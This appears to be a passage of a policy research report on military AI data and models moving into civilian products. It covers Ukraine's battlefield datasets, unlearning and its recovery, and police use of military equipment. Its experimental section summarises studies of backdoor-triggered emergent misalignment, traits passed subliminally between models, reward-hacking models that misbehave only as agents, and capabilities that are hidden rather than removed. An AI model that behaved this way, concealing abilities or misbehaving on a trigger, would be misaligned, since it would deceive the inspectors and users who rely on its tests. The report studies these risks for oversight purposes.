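The sale of the database had no clear civilian benefit that would justify the risk. The Taliban could have used it to identify Afghans who had helped American forces, and their fingerprints would still identify them even if they moved. The buyers were researchers looking for security flaws, and there is no public evidence that anyone used this database to hurt someone. That is partly luck, since anyone else could have placed the winning bid.

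The checks failed before and after the sale. The club warned the manufacturer, the Pentagon and the German armed forces but got little response, according to BornCity's *German white hat hackers buys US military biometrics equipment*. The Pentagon's press secretary said the department could not confirm that the data were authentic and asked for the device back, Gizmodo reported. The club had already exported the whole database, and returning the device would not have recovered any copies.

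### Ukraine's battlefield data

On March 12, 2026, Ukraine's government launched an experimental project to let partners train drone models on real combat footage, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that allied governments and companies had been asking for such data because it can teach models how people and machines behave on a battlefield.

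The main platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labeled frames of targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the military has used the data to train a system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry has an interest in attracting partners, and the 70 percent is hard to interpret because the ministry gives no figure for false alarms.

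Companies must sign a license and pass a check. The ministry's listed criteria exclude companies that have Russian owners or managers, own businesses in Russia, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. These criteria address whether a company is on Ukraine's side but not what it plans to do with its model after the war.

Britain was the first foreign partner to get access to the platform, under an agreement signed on August 24, 2026. Its defense ministry then invited up to a dozen companies to make proposals. The companies must work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the data, which Ukraine anonymizes and releases after a delay to protect its troops (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). They must also clear Ukrainian export controls, according to *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers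 Labs*, a Ukrainian report by Компьютерное Обозрение on the ministry's announcement. By September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the platform, and troops were using three of the resulting products at the front.

Those three products show the limit of the download ban. The video frames stay inside the secure perimeter, but a drone model is useless unless its weights can leave. Controlling who sees the video therefore doesn't by itself give Ukraine control over what a model has learned from it.

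A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, offers visual and thermal images of drones and other aerial targets. Ukrainian agencies built it with the American software company Palantir, and more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* reports that, as of early November, public releases did not specify the data rights or commercial terms. Outsiders therefore do not know whether a company may sell a civilian version of its model.

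The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning...* describes a system that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fiber-optic cables into a sensor. The first trial will protect a defense site from "protestors and hostile actors," and later versions could guard civilian airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. The announcement does not specify which Ukrainian data the system uses.

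It is a little alarming to see protesters in the same phrase as hostile actors before the system has reached a civilian site. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports a similar worry from Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who said that agencies routinely target street activists with surveillance tools built to find terrorists. The British plan doesn't prove that this will happen, but it makes it important to know whether anyone will relabel the data or retest the system before it moves from a base to a railway station.

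The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* promises "trusted safeguards on data, IP and export controls" only in general terms and creates no legal obligations. It also allows the two countries to extend the partnership's outputs to allies if both agree.

Enemy soldiers are filmed without their consent, and some of the footage probably shows people shortly before a drone killed them. Ukraine still has a strong reason to use the footage, because better detection may save its own troops and civilians. That reason doesn't apply to a company that wants to guard a parking lot. The civilian uses are still plans, so there is no record yet of civilian benefit or harm.

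### A threshold carried over

Ukraine's defense ministry chooses new data for its practical value in combat, so the frames probably contain far more targets than an airport camera would see. This difference matters even for a detector that works equally well in combat and at an airport.

Suppose an army uses a detector at a checkpoint where 1 person in 10 is a threat. The detector catches 95 percent of threats and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people there are 100 threats, of whom it catches 95. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless people. The share of alarms that are right is:

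95 / (95 + 45) ≈ 68 percent

An airport then buys the detector and keeps the threshold. Here only 1 person in 10,000 is a threat. Among 1 million passengers there are 100 threats, and the detector again catches 95. But it also flags 5 percent of the 999,900 harmless passengers, which is 49,995 people:

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2 percent

At the checkpoint, a guard who acted on an alarm was right about two times in three. At the airport, the guard would stop more than 500 harmless passengers for each real threat. In general, if p is the share of people who are threats, s the share of threats caught and f the share of harmless people flagged:

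share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The airport would need to cut the false-alarm rate, f, from 5 percent to about 0.0095 percent for even half of its alarms to be correct while still catching 95 percent of threats. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more threats.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed threat does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and correct decisions do no harm, an operator should raise an alarm when the probability of a threat is above F / (F + M). An army that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore raise one when the probability is above 1 percent. An airport may weigh the two errors differently, since its false alarms affect paying passengers who have done nothing wrong.

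Choosing a new threshold is not enough if the probabilities still assume a war zone. Suppose the detector learned from people of whom 1 in 10 was a threat, and it gives someone a 50 percent chance of being one. If threats and harmless people look the same in both places, the correct figure at the airport is found by adjusting the odds:

1 × (1/9,999) / (1/9) ≈ 0.0009

That is a probability of about 0.09 percent. The airport can make this correction only if it knows how common threats were in the training data, which the army may keep secret. It would also need new civilian data to check the assumption that people look the same in both places, since a traveler running for a gate might resemble an attacker.

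### Why deleting the data is not enough

Deleting a military dataset that turns out to be unlawful or unsuitable stops people from training new models on that copy, but it doesn't change the weights of models already trained on it.

Suppose a model has a single weight, 5, which is the average of 2, 4 and 9. Deleting the file that contains the 9 doesn't change the weight. In this case the weight is easy to correct, because multiplying 5 by 3, subtracting 9 and dividing by 2 gives 3, the average of 2 and 4.

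There is generally no such shortcut for neural networks. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the earlier ones, so removing one early photograph would change every later step. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain from the beginning without it, which requires the rest of the data and can be expensive. Developers can also try unlearning, but they have to run experiments to find out how much of the influence it removes.

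If someone had trained a face recognition model on the Kandahar database, returning the scanner to the Pentagon would not have changed the model. Similarly, if Ukraine canceled a company's license, the company would lose access to the frames, but any model it had already taken out would still work. A contract could also require the company to destroy the model's weights, but Ukraine would have to trust the company to find every copy.

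Ajanovic argues that checking a system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the military collected the data or trained the model. The argument is persuasive for secret data, including in cases where the EU AI Act would require civilian developers to document their data. It is less persuasive for FERET or xBD, because their builders published enough for an outsider to find problems years later. How much a late check can find largely depends on whether the records survive and whether the checker is allowed to read them.

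### How often this happens

These four cases can't be used to estimate how often military datasets end up in civilian products. That would require a count of military datasets and a count of those that civilian developers had used, and neither exists. The scanners come closest to a sample. Two of the six held sensitive data, according to The New York Times, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The club bought what it could find, so the six were not a random selection. Even if they had been, the true share among all such devices for sale could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 78 percent.

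The known cases are also unusual because someone had a reason to publicize them. Researchers wanted others to use FERET and xBD, the hackers wanted to expose a security failure, and the British and Ukrainian governments wanted credit for a partnership. A company that trains a commercial model on data from an old defense contract has no such reason. Outsiders would learn of the transfer only if an employee talked or a regulator demanded the training records.

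## Controlled experiments: what a retrained model keeps

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already answer questions about secret reports, but did not learn from them. Under the plan, training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would change the models' weights, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. If a company later built a civilian product on such a model, that product could retain some of what the model had learned.

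The training would use a copy of the company's model in data centers accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Owning the data doesn't determine who may reuse the trained weights, and the published accounts of the plan leave that open.

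Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports a concern from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole Defense Department used one model, staff could get information from it that they weren't cleared to see. A civilian customer of a converted model would be in the same position, with no clearance at all.

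### What has happened since

The Pentagon has been assembling much of what such training would need. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered the armed services to keep catalogs of their data at every classification level for use in AI. In May, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to put their AI on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

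*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, allows agencies to customize models when ordinary commercial ones won't do, and tells them to share the customized models across national security agencies where possible. It also orders data and model exchanges that are accessible from several separate secure networks. The memorandum doesn't mention training on classified data, but sharing customized models this widely would make Mehta's problem harder.

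At the end of August the Pentagon gave its staff ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes as custom variants. "Custom" could mean different weights, or only different security settings around the same weights. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. None of these steps shows that training on classified data has begun, though it could begin without an announcement.

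The Pentagon has also wanted to change how models behave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

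### Military models that researchers have described

Some developers have published results on how military training changed their models. The US Army's Research and Analysis Center fine-tuned three generations of its TRACLM model because general models handled Army jargon poorly. Ruiz and Sell (2024) report that each generation did better on Army tasks in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*.

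EdgeRunner AI, an American company, built a military model small enough to run on a computer with no network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. On the company's own tests of combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, the fine-tuned model matched or beat the much larger GPT-5 in nearly every setting. On standard civilian tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, it did about as well as the original model, except on one mathematics test at one setting.

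This helps the army that uses the model, but it makes a converted model harder to check, because a buyer who ran only the standard tests would see almost no sign of the military training.

The company next studied refusals in *Measuring and eliminating refusals in military large language models* (2026). FitzGerald and colleagues had US Army and special forces veterans write questions that a soldier might legitimately ask. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions, and the most cautious model refused 98.2 percent of them. The researchers then edited a military model's weights, which raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points and reduced its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2 percent. A soldier may need to know at once how a roadside bomb works, but a civilian model with the same weights would be just as likely to tell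 a stranger.

### Measuring what comes back

A test of retained capability needs three scores on the same exam. Let a be the model's score before anyone tries to remove the ability, u its score after removal, and r its score after brief retraining meant to bring the ability back. Then:

share recovered = (r − u) / (a − u)

Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a set of questions about military radar. After removal it scores 27 percent, close to the 25 percent that guessing would earn on questions with four choices. After brief retraining it scores 56 percent:

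(56 − 27) / (60 − 27) = 29/33 ≈ 88 percent

The removal lowered the model's score by 33 points, to 27, but 29 of those points later came back. An inspector who tested the model only before the score recovered would have passed it.

A high share could mean that the ability remained in the weights or that the retraining taught it afresh. To find out which, researchers can give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability. If that model's score rises from 27 to only 30, nearly all of the 29 points came from something the first model had kept. A rise to 55 would mean that the retraining taught the ability.

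The recovered share also misleads when the removal barely worked. A model that goes from 60 to 57 and back to 59 has a recovered share of 67 percent, which sounds better than 88 percent, although the model lost only three points. The three scores should therefore always appear next to the percentage.

### Removing an ability after training

Most unlearning methods are a variation on ordinary training. The developer collects some examples of what the model should forget and some of what it should keep, and adjusts the weights to do badly on the first and well on the second:

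w ← w − η∇(L_keep − λL_forget)

Here λ sets how hard the training pushes toward forgetting. The formula rewards wrong answers on the forbidden topic even if the model keeps the knowledge, and there is often an easier way to produce wrong answers than removing it.

A hypothetical model stores 1,000 facts and has one extra weight, a gate, that multiplies each fact on its way to the output. Setting the gate to zero makes the model fail every question, even though the facts are still stored. Retraining it on 20 of the facts reopens the gate, which brings back the other 980 too. A model that had never learned the facts would gain only the 20. Real networks are much messier, but the example shows how retraining can distinguish hidden facts from removed ones.

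Deeb and Roger (2024) used that idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied several unlearning methods to a language model, retrained it on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, and tested it on others that could not be worked out from the first group. For instance, knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of another. Accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. This figure is the ratio r/a, a different measure from the share above, which is also 88 percent by coincidence. With the invented radar scores, r/a would be 93 percent.

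Later work found unlearning even less reliable. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested leading removal methods against eleven ways of recovering an ability, some using only prompts and others changing the model's internal workings. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the best unlearning methods, a tiny amount of work compared with the many thousands of steps it takes to train a large model.

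The most worrying result for military AI may come from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried to make classifiers forget particular training pictures, which cut accuracy on those pictures to about 50 percent. They then fine-tuned the classifiers only on pictures they had not tried to remove, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100 percent. Classifiers trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning, so the first group had kept some information about those pictures.

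Nobody in that experiment needed the forbidden data. A highway agency that fine-tuned a converted military model on its own pictures of trucks could, in principle, accidentally revive an ability the seller had suppressed and never find out.

However, Deeb and Roger also found that facts a model had learned in a late round of fine-tuning seemed easier to remove than facts from its original training. Developers will often add military knowledge to a finished civilian model, so that knowledge may be easier to remove than the 88 percent figure suggests. It is unclear how far this holds for a model fine-tuned on more than a million military records rather than a short list of invented facts.

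### Leaving the data out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that none is hidden in it. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a second program then decided which to drop. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required.

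The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed topic but matched the other models on everything else. When the researchers fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted relearning the topic for more than ten times as long as models protected by later training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data worked better as models grew. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. With the filter, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine. Those models were small by commercial standards, but the trend is encouraging.

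Filtering has two relevant weaknesses. First, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A civilian model with no military training could likewise make sense of a leaked targeting manual. Second, some abilities aren't contained in any document. A detector trained on civilian trucks has learned about wheels, cargo beds and shadows, which also helps it find military trucks.

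A developer who knows in advance that a model will have civilian uses could also confine what it learns from military data to one group of weights, which can later be deleted. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this method on biology knowledge, using a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted the weights reserved for biology, the model needed seven times as many training steps to recover the knowledge as it did after a standard unlearning method. The approach suits a drone company that plans civilian sales from the start, but it can't be used on a military model that already exists.

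### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer doesn't train the student on the teacher's training data. If the teacher has a suppressed ability that doesn't show in its answers, the student may have no way to acquire it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They taught small models two skills, such as English and Korean or addition and multiplication, then tried to remove one. Their ideal target was a model that had never been taught the unwanted skill. They trained two students to imitate it, one that already had the skill and one that started from random weights.

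Both students ended up behaving much like the target, but the one that had once had the skill regained it quickly with a little retraining, while the one that started from random weights learned it slowly. Since both received the same training, the difference must have come from their starting weights. This is about the clearest evidence there is that a model can keep an ability even when its answers change completely.

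Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They unlearned the skill, partly scrambled the weights and then trained the damaged model to imitate its undamaged self:

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model's weights it replaces, from none at α = 0 to all at α = 1. With strong scrambling, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much compute.

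The student learns whatever the teacher's answers contain, though. If the developer includes questions about radar in the distillation and the military model answers them, the student will learn the answers. The developer has to apply unlearning to the teacher before distilling it, or else ask it only about civilian matters.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Restricting the questions may not be enough. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They discarded any output that contained something besides numbers in the right format and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

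A more serious trait also passed from teacher to student. Researchers made a teacher model hostile to humans, had it write number sequences, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of a normal teacher.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families. Some algebra helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student begin as the same model, and further training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training prompts change when those weights change slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by Jd. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by:

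Δ = ηJᵀJd

To see whether this is toward the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

d · Δ = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student had begun with different weights, its outputs would respond differently to changes in those weights, and it could move away from the teacher.

The Pentagon's plan closely fits the conditions of this argument, because each military version would start as a copy of a commercial model. If the company then trained that commercial model on the military version's answers, even answers about harmless subjects, the military version's traits could pass into it. Reading the answers first wouldn't help, since the owl sequences contained nothing a reader could object to.

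These were mostly preferences and attitudes, which are very different from secret facts. It is hard to see how a list of unrelated numbers could carry the range of a particular radar. Cloud and colleagues did transfer an ability in a much simpler case. A tiny network, again with the same starting weights as its teacher, learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating the teacher's responses to pictures of random noise. It is unknown whether a large model could also pass on an ability such as spotting camouflaged vehicles.

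### When narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

A converted model might also keep a way of behaving, so culture could carry over in its weights even without former officers on the team. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

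In a comparison version, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples behaved normally. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to be what spreads. This makes military data somewhat less worrying, since an artillery manual has an open and lawful purpose and doesn't train a model to deceive the person it serves. Training a model to refuse less also has a different effect. When the researchers tested a model that others had trained to comply with harmful requests, it complied readily but showed much less general hostility.

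In a third, more worrying version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request, and it behaved badly on other subjects only when that phrase appeared. Training data for military models will contain many call signs, message formats and rank titles. If bad behavior became tied to one of those, a civilian tester who never typed it would find nothing wrong.

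The 2026 version of the study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports harmful answers in as many as half of cases for some models, so greater ability did not prevent the problem. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) examines why the behavior spreads. The researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but only by adding a penalty for changing on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became bad in general, which achieved the same result with a smaller change to the weights.

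Harmless training data can also change a model's behavior broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then began to act as though it were living in the 19th century and described the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. This is probably the closest analogy to training a military model, which uses mostly accurate and well-meant material from an unusual setting. A model trained on a million battlefield assessments might come to treat strangers as possible enemies, though nobody has published a test of this.

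A model's bad behavior seems easier to correct than its knowledge is to remove. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior. But in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. A company that converts a military model into a warehouse controller should therefore test it running a warehouse, because good behavior in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave there.

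### How far these results reach

None of these experiments used classified data, and only the work on TRACLM and EdgeRunner's models used military models. The others used biology questions, Korean, arithmetic and owls as stand-ins for military material. Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, though the studies of conduct included GPT-4o, one of the leading models of its time.

Model size could affect the results in either direction. Filtering worked better on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments. But Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that larger models memorize more of their training text, and that every model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appeared more often. A large commercial model might therefore keep more classified detail than a small laboratory one. A fact that appears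 in hundreds of reports is also more likely to leak than one that appears in a single cable.

The experiments on recovery assume that someone can retrain the model. A customer who only exchanges messages with it usually can't, unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Suppression may therefore be good enough for many purposes when a model runs on a company's own servers. It gives much weaker protection when the seller installs a detector on a drone, because the buyer or a thief then has the weights.

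Failure to recover an ability is also weak evidence, since a different method might succeed. Each recovered share is a minimum.

The hardest problem is practical, because a tester can find a, u and r for a classified subject only with an exam whose questions and answers are classified. The civilian company that wants to know whether its model has kept classified knowledge probably can't write that exam, and neither can a civilian regulator. Only the ministry that supplied the data could, and it would have to be willing to keep testing a product it no longer had any interest in.

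### Three ways to build the civilian version

Suppose a company has a civilian base model and a military version of it trained on classified data, and a civilian customer likes what the military version can do.

The company could retrain the military version. This is the cheapest way to keep everything useful that the military training added, such as skill with blurred or partly blocked images. The evidence of retained capability is also strongest for this option. An alarm threshold left over from combat can be reset quickly, but there is no similar setting for knowledge in the weights. The seller would need to retrain the model in several ways, including on ordinary civilian data, test it afterward, and treat a good score on prompts alone as close to worthless.

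Distillation removes more of the military abilities if the company suppresses them first and then trains a student that starts from random weights. This may cost little for a small image model, but for a large language model the company would have to pay for much of the original training again. Using the civilian base model as the student would be far cheaper, since it can already handle language and needs little further training. But it would also recreate the shared starting point that allowed the owl preference to pass from teacher to student.

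The remaining choice is to go back to the civilian base model and fine-tune it on civilian data. Under the Pentagon's plan this should always be possible, because the military training happens on a copy and leaves the original unchanged. The original can't contain anything from the classified data because it was never trained on it, though it may still contain plenty of information about weapons from public text. The base model also lacks the improvements from military training, so the company has to reproduce them with its own data. Its engineers can use what they learned about training methods, as far as secrecy rules allow.

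For large language models, going back to the base model is clearly the best of the three options, and often the best business decision too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the leading model changes every month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A military version of last year's model would have little to offer a company that has a better civilian one. The company would still have to keep the military version's outputs out of its next model's training data, and should keep a record that lets an outsider confirm that it did.

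The choice is harder for a drone company that has trained its only model on combat footage from the start, because it has no civilian base model to return to. It can train a new model on civilian images, perhaps starting from an open one, but this takes time and may give a worse product for a year or two. Or it can retrain its existing model and have a working product right away. A small firm short of money will be drawn to retraining, and its customers won't be able to tell from the product which method it used.

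## Observation: military systems used by civilian agencies and companies

Customers who can't tell how a company built its model can still observe what the product does, but hardly anyone has done this systematically for military AI. The best-measured comparison is a program that gives surplus military equipment to American police. Researchers' initial findings about the program were wrong, even though they had thousands of departments to compare.

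### Surplus equipment for police

In 1990, Congress let the Pentagon pass surplus equipment to other agencies, mainly for drug enforcement. Congress later made the arrangement permanent as the 1033 Program. A police department requests an item, a state coordinator and a federal office review the request, and the department pays only for shipping. More than 8,000 agencies have asked for equipment, including assault rifles, helicopters, mine-resistant vehicles and office supplies. The annual value of the equipment rose from less than $30 million in 2006 to about $750 million in 2014.

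A simple comparison of departments with and without this equipment would be misleading, because police who face more crime may ask for more. Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, tried to get around this by using the Pentagon's budget. High military spending, driven by events such as the war in Afghanistan, leaves more surplus to give away, and it has nothing to do with burglaries in a particular county. They compared counties that often received equipment with counties that seldom did, in years after high spending and years after low spending. Their basic model was:

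crime rate = β × log(1 + value of equipment received the year before) + controls

By the study's most cautious estimate, 10 percent more equipment reduced crime by 5.9 offenses per 100,000 people. That is only 0.24 percent of the average rate, but the extra equipment was worth about $5,800 per county, and the estimated benefit to society was $112,000. The study found no effect on arrests or on the number of suspects killed.

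Matthew Harris and three colleagues at the University of Tennessee published *Peacekeeping Force* in the same journal issue. They found that tactical equipment led to fewer citizen complaints, fewer assaults on officers and more drug arrests, with no increase in deaths of suspects. The Justice Department cited both studies in 2017 when the Trump administration lifted limits that President Obama had placed on the program.

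A third 2017 study, *Militarization and police violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues), had contrasting results. It examined killings by police in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, the only states with suitable data at the time. The expected number of killings the following year was 0.287 in a county that received no equipment and 0.656 in one that received the largest amount in the data, about $2.5 million.

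Most counties would experience a smaller effect than the jump from nothing to the maximum suggests. The estimate implies that doubling the value of equipment, for example from $50,000 to $100,000, raises expected killings by about 4 percent (2^0.055 ≈ 1.04).

Departments that expect violence might also request more equipment, so Delehanty and colleagues repeated the test with dogs shot by police, since departments don't request rifles to deal with dogs. Police killed more dogs in counties with more equipment, which makes it less likely that dangerous suspects explain the whole pattern. But a department whose officers were already quick to shoot might both request rifles and kill more dogs. Delehanty and colleagues called their analysis "relatively preliminary."

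### Why the answers changed

Two studies published online in December 2020 and in print in 2021 overturned the finding that military equipment reduced crime. One problem, according to *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* by Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues, was that the earlier researchers had used county totals, although individual departments receive the equipment.

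Suppose a county contains a city with 1,000 crimes a year and a suburb with 100. The suburb's police get an armored vehicle, and crime there doesn't change. Crime in the city falls to 900 for unrelated reasons. The county's total drops from 1,100 to 1,000, so in county data the vehicle seems to have cut crime by 9 percent.

Gunderson and colleagues reproduced the 2017 results with the old data, but when they used newer records for individual departments, they found no reduction in crime. Those records existed because the Obama administration had required departments to take inventory every quarter, according to Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020).

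The old data also had gaps. They listed what departments held in 2014, with shipping dates, and researchers treated the list as a history of what each department had owned. But departments return equipment, destroy it or pass it to one another, so a department that received 50 rifles in 2008 and sent back 40 in 2012 would appear to have had only 10 all along. Kenneth Lowande of the University of Michigan and a student reported in Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020) that about one in five weapons and vehicles leaves a department within five years, and that the government did not keep the inventories from before 2014.

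In the second study, Lowande, in *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, used 3.8 million archived inventory records to measure these errors, and then looked for a better test. In 2015 the Obama administration had recalled certain weapons and vehicles, which forced several hundred departments to give them up while others kept similar equipment. Mummolo, in *Re-evaluating police militarization*, explains that some places escaped the recall for arbitrary reasons that probably had nothing to do with crime. Lowande could therefore compare the changes in the two groups:

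effect = (change where police lost equipment) − (change where police kept it)

If violent crime rose by 10 offenses per 100,000 people in the first group and by 11 in the second, the estimated effect of losing the equipment would be −1. Lowande's actual estimates for violent crime and officer safety were negligible or too small to detect.

This is much stronger evidence than the 2017 studies, but it doesn't prove that the equipment does nothing. An effect as small as the one Bove and Gavrilova reported would be hard to detect. The recall also shows what happens when police lose equipment, which may differ from what happens when they get it. If a department had adopted military tactics along with an armored vehicle, its officers could have kept using the tactics after returning the vehicle.

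The same faults weaken the case that equipment makes police more violent. Delehanty and colleagues also used county totals and the 2014 list, and the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) notes that the data problems also affect studies of this kind. So the program has no well-supported benefit for public safety, and its effect on killings is uncertain. The White House still ordered agencies in April 2025 to give local police more surplus military equipment.

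### From equipment to software

Lawson (2019), in *Police Militarization and the Use of Lethal Force*, also found more killings by police in departments that received more military equipment, but did not blame the equipment. Lawson treated militarization as a state of mind and the transfers as a rough measure of it. Lawson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a direct link from equipment to killings makes little sense because most officers never use the equipment. Harris drew a similar lesson from the opposite result, saying that better relations with the public were "about the people, not the equipment" (Mccoy (2017), in *Study finds tactical gear does not cause police to be more aggressive*).

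If they are right, the surplus program mostly shows which departments want military products, and the same should be true of software. A police force that buys a tool designed for hunting insurgents may already think of its work that way, so a researcher who found more aggressive policing there could easily blame the tool for habits the force already had.

The finding of little or no effect on crime applies less well to software. An armored truck may spend most of the year in a garage, whereas officers may use a search program on every shift. Unlike a truck, software that ranks suspects also influences whom officers stop, so its errors can affect people who never see anything that looks military.

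Studies of soldiers on patrol are a little more relevant, since patrols also affect daily police work. In Cali, Colombia, researchers randomly chose which city blocks would get recurring military patrols, checked crime records and surveyed more than 10,000 residents. They gave the result in the title of their paper, *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security* (Blair and Weintraub, 2023). *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?* found that the 2025 National Guard deployment in Washington, DC, reduced robberies and thefts but had no detectable effect on homicides, and that assaults with dangerous weapons increased. The Washington result is weak evidence for military methods as such, because more uniformed people on the street might discourage thieves whatever their training.

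*1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization* points out that researchers still know little about how police departments use surplus military equipment such as rifles. Software should be easier to study in one respect, because a search program can record every query, but getting access to those records is difficult. Researchers would also need to know which version a department was running, because a supplier can change the product overnight without changing its name.

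### Palantir

Palantir is the largest test of whether software built for intelligence agencies can succeed with civilian customers. Its founders started it in 2003 with an idea from PayPal, where analysts had used software to find fraud. The CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor, and Palantir's engineers worked closely with intelligence analysts to develop the first product, now called Gotham. The technology therefore moved from civilian to intelligence use (a spin-on) before Palantir adapted it for civilian customers (a spin-off).

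Gotham combines records from separate databases into objects, such as a person, a car or a phone, and shows the links between them. An analyst can start with a phone number, find its owner, and then find everyone who shared an address with that person. The software can also restrict who sees each record and log what each user views, which intelligence agencies need because their staff have different clearances.

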